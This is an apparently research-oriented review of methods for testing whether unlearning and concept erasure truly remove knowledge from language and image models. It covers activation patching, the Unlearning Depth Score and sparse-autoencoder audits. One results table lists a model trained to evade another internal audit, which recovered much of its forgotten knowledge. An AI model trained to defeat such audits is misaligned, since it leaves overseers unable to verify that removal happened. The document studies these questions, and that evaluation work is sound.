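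A successful patch proves only that the copied activation was enough to change the output. Another pathway might have produced the same change, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out. A failed patch doesn't prove that the activation is irrelevant, since it may affect the output only in combination with something the researcher did not copy.

Copying only part of an activation is even riskier. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes patches that succeed through a direction the model does not normally use. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome, but later layers ignore it. The second coordinate is always 0, though later layers would answer "Paris" if it rose to 1. Patching from Paris into Rome along the diagonal (1, 1) turns the Rome activation (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the model answers "Paris".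 Copying the whole Paris activation gives (1, 0), which correctly leaves the answer unchanged. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about how common such misleading patches are in practice.

Patching in even a whole activation can give misleading results if the receiving model would never produce that activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and that only some of these shifts are harmful.

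### Patching between two models

Cross-model patching gives two models the same text and copies activations from one to the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced it to explain why two fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B were better than the original at tracking objects in a text. Copying the outputs of a single group of attention heads into the original was enough to raise its performance to theirs.

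Patching activations between two models works only if both represent the same information along the same directions. An edited model usually meets that condition well enough because it starts from the original's weights. TOFU's retrained models usually do too, because they are fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model.

Token position also matters. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) exchanged activations between language models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, which had changed their answers about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In the two models that Laubrock traced stage by stage, activations from the middle layers onward transferred this change only if they came from positions after the text, such as those of the question. *Weight Patching* (2026) observes that a patch shows where information takes effect, which need not be where the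 weights store it.

### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned cross-model patching into a score for unlearned models. It runs from 0, when the target is intact, to 1, when it is as absent as in the retrained model. The calculation for one fact goes as follows:

1. Give the original model a question with its correct answer, and record the log-probability of each token that states the fact, such as an author's name.
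2. Run the original again, but at one layer replace the activations that predict those tokens with the retrained model's. Record how far the average log-probability falls, and repeat for every layer.
3. Keep the layers where the drop exceeds 0.05. At these layers the original encodes something that the retrained model lacks.
4. Repeat step 2 with the edited model's activations.
5. At each remaining layer, divide the edited model's drop by the retrained model's, and clip the ratio to the range from 0 to 1.
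6. Average the ratios, weighting each layer by the retrained model's drop.

The score for the whole model is the average over all facts. In this example with three layers, the drops are in natural-log units per token:

| Layer | Drop, retrained model | Drop, edited model | Ratio | Weight × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

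The score is (0.1 + 0.5 + 1.6) / (0.4 + 1.0 + 1.6), or 0.73. At layer 3, just before the output, the edited model matches the retrained one, so an output test would not detect a problem. The score is below 1 because the original model can still use what the edited model's layers 1 and 2 contain. An edit that changed only layer 3 would still score 1.6/3.0, or 0.53. A middling score can therefore mean that the target is intact in every layer but the last, although the last layer counts for less in a model with more layers.

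The baseline in step 2 accounts for the original model's ability to recover the fact after a patch. Its later layers can retrieve the fact again from other tokens, which the patch has not changed. When they do, patching in even the retrained model's activations does little harm, so the patched layer gets little weight or is dropped.

Lee and colleagues applied the score to the TOFU benchmark, with the biographies of 10% of the authors as the forget set. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, facts had an average of 10.9 layers above the threshold. One model, which was preference-trained to say it didn't know, is an example of suppression. For an author who writes "historical fiction", the retrained model's activations at layer 13 lowered the log-probability by 1.299, but the edited model's lowered it by only 0.299. The fact's overall score was 0.209, although most of the fact appeared to be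 gone under the logit lens, which applies the output step directly to earlier layers.

If no retrained model exists, an evaluator can still patch the edited model's activations into the original and average the drops. Across 150 edited models, this average gave almost exactly the same ranking as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994. However, it lacks the full score's fixed scale, so the evaluator cannot tell when a drop is large enough.

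### Checking the score on partly retrained models

Lee and colleagues tested the score on models trained without part of the forget set. A good score should rise in proportion to the share left out.

| Share of the forget set never seen | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

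The top and bottom rows provide little evidence about the score. The 1.000 comes from dividing the retrained model's drops by themselves, and the values near 0 come from patching the original model into itself. The two middle rows do test the score, and it passes both tests.

They also give a rough idea of its accuracy for individual facts. Suppose in the 1B models every unseen fact scores *u* and every seen fact scores *s*. Then 0.1*u* + 0.9*s* = 0.153 and 0.5*u* + 0.5*s* = 0.496, which gives *u* ≈ 0.92 and *s* ≈ 0.07. Chance differences can lower a clipped ratio but can't raise it above 1, so on these assumptions a second retrained model would score about 0.92, and a perfect edit shouldn't be expected to score higher.

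The score also varies by type of question. Lee and colleagues broke down the results for one model that had learned to answer "I don't know":

| What the answer states | Number of facts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 21 | 0.624 |
| A biographical detail | 75 | 0.049 |
| A description | 162 | 0.042 |
| A book or other title | 88 | 0.038 |
| A person's name | 15 | 0.025 |

They suggest that "I don't know" works as a negation of "yes", so the training alters deeper processing for yes-or-no questions than for names or titles. A simpler possibility is that the difference comes from where the fact appears in the answer. The test supplies the start of the correct answer and measures only the tokens that state the fact. For a name, the model has already received "The author's full name is", so it is past the point where it would have said "I don't know". For a yes-or-no question, the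 fact is the first word of the answer, where the training taught the model to say something else. Asking for names in one-word answers would show whether the position or the type of question matters.

### Why a score of 1 is ambiguous

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) give evidence that the depth score tracks something important. They retrained edited models on some of the forgotten authors and counted how many facts about other forgotten authors came back. The table shows some of the results. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Utility measures performance on material the model should keep.

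| Edited model | Depth score | Facts revived | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, deep | 0.99 | 0.0% | Not reported |
| Gradient difference, deep | 0.97 | 2.5% | 0.56 |
| "I don't know" preference training | 0.81 | 2.0% | 0.57 |
| Trained to evade another internal audit | 0.76 | 38.7% | 0.47 |
| Gradient difference, shallow | 0.34 | 80.0% | 0.44 |
| RMU, shallow | 0.17 | 69.5% | Not reported |

Models with scores near 1 barely recovered, while those with low scores recovered most of what they had lost. Scores around 0.8 are less reassuring, since two models with similar scores had revival rates of 2% and 39%.

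The deep RMU model looks like the best of the six, but without a utility figure we can't tell whether the edit removed the target or wrecked the model. The depth score doesn't distinguish these cases either, because its ratios are clipped at 1. In the three-layer example, a clean removal would produce drops of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6, while a badly damaged model might produce drops of 2.0, 5.0 and 8.0. The unclipped ratio is 1 for the clean removal and 5 for the damaged model, but after clipping both score exactly 1.

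An edit can also suppress the target too much without harming anything else. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim et al., 2025) used the logit lens to compare the right answer with a random wrong one. A model with no knowledge of the answer would favour the right answer half the time. After unlearning with gradient difference, the right answer won only about 20% of comparisons in some of layers 18 to 27. An outsider could identify the right answer from how consistently the model avoids it. The clipped score can't reveal this over-suppression either.

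Lee and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise checking general performance alongside the score. That would reveal a badly damaged model, but an average over many abilities could easily miss damage confined to a few neighbours.

### Patching neighbours and controls

The same patches could separate these cases if the evaluator also ran them on facts the edit should have left alone. For a fictitious author in the forget set, neighbours might be retained authors from the same country or genre, and controls might be facts about geography. The table gives invented average drops over the three layers. It assumes each edited model's drop on the target is the same multiple of the retrained model's at every layer.

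| Source of the activations | Target | Neighbour | Control | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Clean removal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Target pushed too far | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Neighbour-selective damage | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1 |
| General damage | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1 |
| Suppression near the output | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The depth score identifies only the suppressed target. The neighbour and control columns distinguish the two kinds of damage from clean removal, and the unclipped drop on the target shows which edit went too far.

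The depth score would be unreliable for neighbours, however, because the original and retrained models both learned those facts, so the retrained model's drop would be close to zero. Most layers would fall below the 0.05 threshold, and dividing by the small drops in the rest would give erratic ratios. Subtracting the retrained model's drop from the edited model's works better. In the example, the drop from neighbour-selective damage is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 larger than the drop from retraining, and the drop from general damage is 3.9 larger.

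No published study appears to have done this. Lee and colleagues patched only forget-set facts. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) compares edited and retrained models on retained examples, but only by their predictions. Wang and colleagues measured how far activations for neighbouring prompts move in erased image models, which does not show whether the movement matters to later layers. Lee and colleagues suggest that a similar patching procedure could work for diffusion models but leave it to future work.

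The original model's later layers read information from its original place. Lee and colleagues argue that these layers can correct some distortion, but they could hardly correct a complete rotation, so a large drop after patching might mean that information has moved, not that it is lost. As with old probes, fitting a linear map first would help to distinguish the two cases. The evaluator should fit it on unrelated text so that the map doesn't restore the target itself.

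The other concern is that RMU is designed to push activations far from their usual range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites work showing that patching results become less reliable as the distance between the original and patched activations grows. An evaluator could move the original model's activations the same distance in random directions to see how much of the drop comes from distance alone.

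### Which components an edit changes

Researchers have also used patching to find out which parts of a model an edit acts on. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made an early attempt. They treated each MLP as a memory whose output is

sum of (coefficient × value vector)

The value vectors are weights, so they stay the same for every input. The coefficients depend on the input and determine how much of each vector to add. Hong and colleagues used gradient difference and a form of preference training to make Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each. They then restored one kind of component at a time from the original model, usually in five consecutive layers. A recovery score of 1 means the output scores returned to their original values, and 0 means no improvement.

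| Restored from the original | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs in deep layers | Above 0.4 |
| MLP coefficients in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at best |

Hong and colleagues concluded that these methods leave stored knowledge in place and change how the model retrieves it. The last row is the best evidence that the knowledge stays in place, because the model recovered almost fully while still using the edited value vectors. The late coefficients are weaker evidence because they came from a run of the original model, so they already reflected whatever its earlier layers had retrieved, like the restored neuron in the "Nobel Peace" circuit. The edited model's earlier layers might no longer retrieve the fact.

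If edits mostly affect retrieval, it might be better to aim them at the place where a model looks up facts. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2025) compares two ways of choosing which components to train. The first, output tracing, selects the components with the largest measured effect on the answer. For example, causal tracing corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise and identifies activations that bring back the answer when restored. The second, fact lookup, selects the MLP layers that add an attribute, such as an athlete's sport, to the representation of the subject. Later components extract the attribute and turn it into an answer.

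Guo and colleagues located the lookup layers for sports facts by training probes and finding where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For more varied facts, they patched individual paths between components, first to identify the parts that write the answer directly to the output, then to identify the MLPs that act through those parts. They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained about the same number of weights under each approach.

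One experiment edited models to give the wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the correct sports of half the athletes. After edits based on output tracing, the models recovered the correct sports for up to 63% of the other half, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits. Probes on the early layers could still read the original sport almost perfectly after output-tracing edits, but far less well after fact-lookup edits. On the more varied facts, fact-lookup edits also wrongly changed the answers to similar questions slightly less often.

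The relearning result has limited support, because on the other tasks all the edits were either too easy or too hard to reverse. For sports facts, the probe result is also partly circular, since Guo and colleagues used probes to choose the layers. The multiple-choice tests avoid that circularity. Only the fact-lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions about the athletes, leading the alternatives by more than 40 percentage points.

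### Neurons that hide the target

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of suppression in individual neurons, by which they mean single numbers in a layer's activations. They estimated each neuron's influence on an answer as

activation × gradient of the answer's probability with respect to that activation

The value is positive if the neuron supports the answer and negative if it works against it. Removing a fact should weaken the support, but most of the unlearning methods that Yang and colleagues tested on Llama 3.2 3B mainly strengthened the opposition. They call the neurons that cause this "spurious unlearning neurons". In a model edited with gradient difference, these neurons appeared mostly in the queries and keys of the attention layers, which control how information passes between tokens.

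They then developed a method, SSIUU, that penalises growth in negative influence during unlearning. To test it, they retrained edited models on 10% of the forget set and measured accuracy on the rest, where the models had scored 0% before retraining. Accuracy rose to 68.4% after gradient ascent, 48.1% after gradient difference, 18.3% after NPO and 14.8% after SSIUU. The questions had three options, so a model that went back to guessing would score about 33%. So only the first two results clearly indicate that knowledge survived, and the difference between NPO and SSIUU means little. In a second test on TOFU, which scored answers by word overlap, SSIUU also recovered least, at 31.8 against 45.4 for gradient difference.

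The influence scores are estimated from gradients. Yang and colleagues did not patch the suspect neurons back to their original values, which would have tested directly whether those neurons hide the target. If Yang and colleagues are right about the attention layers, the depth score can also miss facts that remain in the model, because it patches only the positions that predict the answer. An edit that stopped the fact from reaching those positions would score close to 1, even if the fact remained fully encoded at the subject's name. The low revival rates of high-scoring models in Song and colleagues' tests suggest that this is uncommon, but patching the subject's position too would show whether it had happened in a given model.

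### Where the model settles on an answer

The depth score copies activations into a model that has already learned the target. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction, copying activations from the original model into the retrained one. This gives a cleaner result because the retrained model never learned the fact, so if the right answer appears, it must have come from the copied activation.

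The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and the TOFU split that removes 5% of the authors. Without patching, the retrained model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly, since many words in an answer are easy to guess from the ones before. Copying one activation from the original model at the position before each token raised this to 100%. Copying from intermediate layers also worked, which is more informative than success at the last layer, where success is almost guaranteed because only the output step remains.

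Kim and colleagues divide the computation into formation, when the model assembles the answer, and readout, when the remaining layers convert it into output scores. The boundary is the earliest layer where copying succeeds and continues to succeed at every later layer. It varied widely from token to token, so an edit at one fixed layer will come too early for some facts and too late for others. The boundary marks where the answer is settled at the position that predicts it, while the lookup that Guo and colleagues targeted happens earlier, at the subject.

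The distinction suggests one source of diffuse damage. The retrained model can read out a fact it never learned, so readout must be a general ability used for many facts. An edit that changes the readout layers to block one answer may therefore disturb others. Kim and colleagues tested this by applying existing methods' losses at each token's estimated boundary, so that the later layers are not updated. The retrained model scored 0.943 on utility, which is the average overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones for retained authors, real authors and general facts.

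| Method | Utility, usual form | Utility, loss applied at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.797 | 0.944 |
| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 |
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 |

Three of the four methods recovered nearly all the lost utility. RMU had little to recover because it already acts at a middle layer. These results come from single runs, and the averages don't separate neighbours from controls, but the results suggest that much of the damage came from altering shared readout and was avoidable.

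We can be less certain that an edit at the boundary removes the target. Kim and colleagues' own method makes the activation there perpendicular to the direction that the output step uses for the target token. Its forget-set results closely matched the retrained model's, with a statistical score of 0.89 out of 1. The match held when they rephrased the questions, but rounding the weights to 4 bits reduced the score to 0.30, which they attribute to an update too narrow to survive the rounding. The activation's other directions could also still carry the fact, because the method constrains only one, and neither test shows whether relearning would bring the fact back.

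## Comparing and restoring sparse features

Patching copies a whole activation, which mixes the target with everything else the model represents at that point. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation as a combination of a few of them. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts, so a researcher can examine the target and its neighbours separately.

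### One dictionary for two models

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, use a common design, the Top-K SAE. For an activation *h* it computes

x = (h − μ) / σ

z = TopK(ReLU(E(x − b) + c))

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line rescales each coordinate by its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training data. In the second line, the encoder matrix E and the constants b and c produce one number per feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The result *z* is the activation's code. The third line rebuilds the activation from the code, using the columns of the decoder matrix D, which are the feature directions. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖². In the largest layers Shi and colleagues studied, activations have 1,280 numbers and the dictionary has 5,120 features, of which at most 32 are active at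 once.

To compare an edited model with the original, Shi and colleagues train a single SAE on the original model, freeze it and use it to encode both models' activations. Because the dictionary is the same, any difference between the codes must come from the activations. If each model had its own SAE, a feature in one dictionary might have no counterpart in the other. Like cross-model patching, this method assumes that the edited model mostly keeps the original's directions.

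The table shows how different edits might affect three features if the target is horse. The numbers are invented, and each represents a feature's average strength on prompts about its own concept.

| | Horse feature | Donkey feature | Truck feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Targeted removal | 0.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| Suppression in later layers | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Neighbour-selective damage | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
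| General damage | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

In the ideal case the target's features fade while those of neighbours and controls hold steady.

### Directions outside the dictionary

A dictionary trained only on the original model has no feature for a direction that the edit created. Suppose it has two features, (1, 0, 0) for the target and (0, 1, 0) for a neighbour, and the original model represents the target as (3, 0, 0). If the edit moves the target to (0, 0, 3), neither feature activates and the target appears to be gone. The only warning is the reconstruction error, which rises from zero to the whole activation, so checking it is necessary. But this check is not sufficient, because if the edit moves the target to (0, 3, 0), the target looks like the neighbour and the reconstruction is still perfect.

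The reconstruction error is large even before the edit. Shi and colleagues found that, across 201 SAEs, the SAEs explained 51% of the variance in the original models' activations and 45% in the edited models'. In the worst case, the figure was 22 points lower for the edited model than for the original.

The part of a model's activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can affect the output. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues took a model from which UCE had erased cats and replaced its activations with an SAE's reconstructions. They changed nothing else, yet cats reappeared in 16% to 34% of images, depending on how long the SAE had trained. The edit probably suppressed cats partly through changes that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and a comparison of features alone would have missed those changes.

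### Restoring features in image classifiers

If an edit has weakened the target's features, a researcher can increase their activations again and see whether the target returns. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Suppression or Deletion* for twelve unlearning methods on a vision transformer, which reads an image as a grid of patches. They used the methods to make the model forget birds from CIFAR-10 and petrol pumps from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

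They looked for features that are active on most pictures of a class and on little else. They scored each feature by the harmonic mean of two proportions: how many of the pictures that activate it belong to the class, and how many of the class's pictures activate it. They kept the 20 highest-scoring features for birds and the 40 highest-scoring for petrol pumps. Switching these off in the original model lowered accuracy on the class by 83 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, while average accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly. Judging only by the model's answers, a small set of features can therefore be necessary for one class but not for the others.

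To restore a class, they ran the same picture through both models and set each chosen feature in the edited model to

edited value + 10 × (original value − edited value)

They then decoded the result and ran the remaining layers. The table gives percentage accuracy on the forgotten class. For birds, it shows the best result from layers 8, 9 and 10.

| Method | Birds, before | Birds, best restored | Pumps, before | Pumps, layer 8 | Pumps, layer 10 |
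|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from a checkpoint | 0.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 99.0 |
| AdvNegGrad | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 82.0 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 99.8 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 95.9 |
| L1-Sparse | 0.0 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 84.7 | 96.9 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 33.2 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 94.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 84.7 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 86.7 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 82.3 |
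| SSD | 1.3 | 48.3 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 38.6 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 27.2 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Bad-T | 9.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Eight of the twelve methods recovered to above 80% on both datasets. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress a class without deleting it, and that EU-K, which resets whole layers, does delete it.

The first row is a reason to doubt that reading. Retraining on the other nine classes is supposed to be the reference for removal, but the retrained model recovers as well as almost any other. Jang and colleagues explain that it began from a checkpoint pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger image collection, and kept the features it had learned there. That collection contains many kinds of bird and probably petrol pumps too, so the model was not trained from the start without the forgotten class.

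A second explanation is that the restoration itself supplies the answer. The feature values come from running the original model on the same bird picture, and the factor of 10 amplifies them, so a feature that is 2 in the original model and 0 in the edited one becomes 20. Such an activation may push any network with suitable later layers towards "bird", whether or not that network retained any information of its own about birds. Amplifying the same number of random features by the same amount would have helped to test this, but Jang and colleagues did not try it.

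EU-K's zeros are also ambiguous. If the method reset only layers after the one being steered, the bird features could be intact at that layer but unusable by the reset layers. The petrol-pump results also depend heavily on the layer steered. SCRUB looks like deletion at layer 8 but suppression at layer 10, after which little of the network remains to interfere with the steering.

### SAE-Audit

Shi and colleagues designed SAE-Audit, a test with more controls, for image models that have had concepts erased. They applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with thirteen concepts and six erasure methods, for a total of 78 concept–method pairs. They could test 67 of these. In the other 11, too few prompts met the entry conditions, mostly because the edited model still drew the concept.

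They start with paired prompts that differ only in the target, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same prompt with a dog. For each feature, let *d* be its average value on the cat prompt minus its average value on the dog prompt. Two scores follow:

- specificity A = |mean of *d* in the original model| / standard deviation of *d* in the original model
- persistence R = mean of *d* in the edited model / mean of *d* in the original model, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

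A is high when the feature responds to cats strongly and consistently. R is near 1 if the edit left that response alone and near 0 if the edit removed or reversed the response. The audit ranks features by A(1 − R). Suppose a feature is 2.0 higher on cat prompts in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so A is 4. If the difference falls to 0.2 after the edit, R is 0.1 and the feature scores 3.6. If it falls only to 1.8, R is 0.9 and the feature scores 0.4.

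The top ten features at each of three places in the U-Net then give a direction to inject:

new activation = h + ασ(Dπ)

Here π holds the original model's mean *d* for the chosen features and zero for all others. The strength α, between 0.5 and 32, is the value that worked best on a separate set of scenes. The same direction is added at every position and denoising step, for every prompt. Because this direction is added to the edited model's activation, the result does not include the SAE's reconstruction error.

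A pair counts as recovered if an image classifier finds the target significantly more often after the injection than after a matched random one, with a margin of at least 20 percentage points. The random injection applies the same values to other features, much like the random-direction controls in linear erasure.

### What came back

Shi and colleagues ran the audit twice, with two ways of choosing the three places. The contrast ranking compares the size of the original model's response to the target with its variation across prompts, and the relative ranking compares it with background activity. The audit recovered 22 of the 67 pairs with the contrast ranking and 37 with the relative ranking. Forty pairs met the rule under at least one ranking, although giving each pair two chances makes success more likely. These included 26 of the 28 pairs for objects and nudity but only 14 of the 39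 for styles and copyrighted content. The two object pairs that did not meet the rule were cat and fire hydrant after the version of ESD that does not change cross-attention.

The next table compares the percentage of images in which the classifier found the target under different injections, all using the relative ranking. The overall column also includes nudity.

| Injection | Overall | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted content |
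|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random features | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Features of the wrong concept | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Average difference, without an SAE | 20 | 20 | 37 | 4 |
| Features with the largest response | 22 | 57 | 8 | 0 |
| Features chosen by SAeUron's score | 35 | 62 | 22 | 20 |
| Features chosen by A(1 − R) | 40 | 68 | 24 | 17 |

SAeUron is an earlier erasure method built on SAEs. Random and wrong-concept features scored low, which rules out the idea that any large disturbance brings the target back. Another control used the features that still responded after the edit, ranked by A × R. With the contrast ranking, these features restored the target in 4% of images, compared with 22% for features whose response had faded.

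The results in the styles column are a reason for caution about failed recoveries. Adding the plain average difference between paired prompts restored styles more often than any set of sparse features did. For Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, it met a similar recovery rule in 9 of 14 pairs, while the A(1 − R) features succeeded in none. Those three styles may be spread over more features than the audit selected. An edited model that fails to respond to 30 chosen features could still respond to other directions, and Shi and colleagues do not treat a negative result as proof of removal.

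The success rates can also be misleading, because the classifiers sometimes counted fragments as successes. With the relative ranking, the classifier found a bicycle in every image for all five bicycle pairs. The prompts also asked for a person, but only 1% of those images contained one, because repeated bicycle frames filled the rest. For Seurat, adding "a pointillist painting" as an alternative label cut the success rate after one edit from 94% to 19%.

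### A fresh test with cats

Shi and colleagues describe these results as exploratory because they chose one detail of the method after seeing pilot test results and ran the relative ranking on test scenes they had already inspected. They therefore rebuilt the audit for the concept of cats erased with UCE, fixed every setting and generated images for six new kinds of scene.

The classifier found a cat in 7 of 48 images after the injection and in 0 of 48 after a random injection. That gain of 15 points is below the paper's margin of 20. In the exploratory test, the same concept and method had reached 76%. Part of the drop is because the new test kept prompts on which even the original model did poorly. The classifier found a cat in only 21 of the original model's 48 images. But the injection's 7 images are only a third of those 21, which is still well below the earlier rate.

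Human raters saw a stronger effect. In a sample of 20 images per condition, a majority of raters recognised a cat in 12 images after the injection and in 2 after the random injection. A pilot on a newer image model, FLUX.1-schnell, used the English springer spaniel as the target. The target count was 11 of 48 images with the injection, 8 with the random control and 6 with no injection. The disturbance caused by injecting anything at all might therefore account for two of the five extra images.

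Another test on the fresh scenes checked whether faded features are the right ones to restore. At equal strength, restoring the features chosen by A(1 − R) brought back a cat in 8 of 48 images, while restoring those chosen by SAeUron's score brought one back in 21. How much a feature fades therefore only partly indicates how much it matters for drawing the target.

### Where the restored cat comes from

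Shi and colleagues warn that the injected direction itself carries information about the target, because it comes from the original model. In an early version of the audit, they tested how much by injecting the cat direction into a model from which ESD had erased cats and asking it for dogs or trucks. The table gives counts out of 40 images.

| | Dogs, when asked for dogs | Cats, when asked for dogs | Trucks, when asked for trucks | Cats, when asked for trucks |
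|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Edited model | 32 | 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Edited, random injection | 35 | 3 | 25 | 0 |
| Edited, cat injection | 20 | 29 | 22 | 5 |

Injecting the cat direction produced cats in 29 of 40 pictures where nobody had asked for one. The edited model must still be able to turn that direction into a cat-like animal, but it may no longer be able to produce the direction itself. It could even be using general animal-drawing skills to build the cat from the injected information. The experiment lacks a comparison with a model trained from the start without cats. If the same injection made that model draw cats, a successful recovery would not be evidence of suppression. This is a real possibility, because in the TULIP experiment a retrained language model could read out copied facts it had never learned.

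The second row of the table shows neighbour damage. Erasing cats made the model lose 8 of its 40 dogs and none of its trucks.

In diffusion models, faded features are also weaker evidence of removal because each model builds on its own half-finished image. If the edited model has started to draw an empty pavement, its cat features will be weak because the image contains no cat, even if the model could still represent one. Shi and colleagues checked this for cats erased with UCE by giving both models the original model's half-finished images. The chosen features still faded, with typical values of R between 0.03 and 0.13, so the edit had changed the model's response to the same input. But when they ranked the features again under these conditions, only 8 of the 30 were selected again.

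### Features and neighbours in language models

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a suite of tests for SAEs, one of which measures unlearning. The unlearning test finds features that are active more often on biology text from the WMDP benchmark than on Wikipedia text, then forces them to negative values whenever they would be active. With a good SAE, this lowers the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions but preserves its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the scoring rule as the best unlearning result among settings that keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99.

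Comparing features against Wikipedia is a weak test of neighbouring knowledge, because it will also favour features for biology in general, which are rarer in an encyclopedia than in biology papers. The model needs those features for harmless biology. A single limit on overall MMLU accuracy could hide the resulting damage, since biology makes up a small part of the benchmark.

Two other tests in the suite come closer to measuring selectivity, although they remove concepts from activations without changing the model. Targeted Probe Perturbation trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as professions, then switches off the features most relevant to one class. The score is the drop in that class's probe accuracy minus the average drop for the other probes. If the nurse probe loses 30 points and the others lose 5, the score is 0.25. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a probe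 that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender, and measures how much switching off the gender features corrects it.

Neither the perturbation test nor the spurious-correlation test is reliable enough to settle the question. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the tests five times on the same SAE. When the perturbation test switched off 50 features, the average score was 0.094, and two single scores would have to differ by 0.083 to be distinguishable from noise. When the tests switched off 500 features, both gave an SAE worse scores the longer it had trained. On artificial data with known features, when the spurious-correlation test switched off many features, its score fell as the SAE's true quality rose. Chanin did not examine the unlearning test.

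### CRISP and harmless biology

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses a better comparison text, general biology papers. It selects features that are much more active on papers about expert-level virology than on these, then fine-tunes the model to reduce those features' activity on the virology text while keeping its activations on general biology close to the original model's. The paper compares this method with RMU and with ELM, which shifts the model's predictions about the target towards those for a harmless alternative. The table shows percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

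| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | School and college biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| | ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 |
| | ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 |

On Llama, RMU lowered accuracy by 9 points in ordinary biology but by less than 2 on MMLU, so its damage was neighbour-selective. ELM lowered them by nearly 15 and 6 points. CRISP reduced hazardous accuracy more than either method and lost less than 3 points in ordinary biology. On Gemma, it lost less than 1 point in biology and affected the target about as much as the other two did. Much of the harm that RMU and ELM did to biology was therefore avoidable. CRISP's advantage was smaller for computer security, where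 no method did much damage to harmless computer science on Llama.

But multiple-choice questions understate the damage, because a model can evidently choose the right answers about biology and still write about it less well than before. Ashuach and colleagues had the models write about topics such as genetics and infection, and another language model rated the fluency of the text from 0 to 2. Llama's rating fell from 1.24 to 0.77 after CRISP, 0.56 after RMU and 0.25 after ELM.

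Two of the features CRISP chose in Gemma were automatically labelled as being about flowers and financial crises. On closer inspection, the flower feature also responded to text on viral replication, and the financial one to text on poisoning and terrorism. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that the SAE had entangled these concepts or that the labels were incomplete. If the features are entangled, suppressing them might also affect what the model knows about flowers or finance, and tests of biology would be a poor way to detect this.

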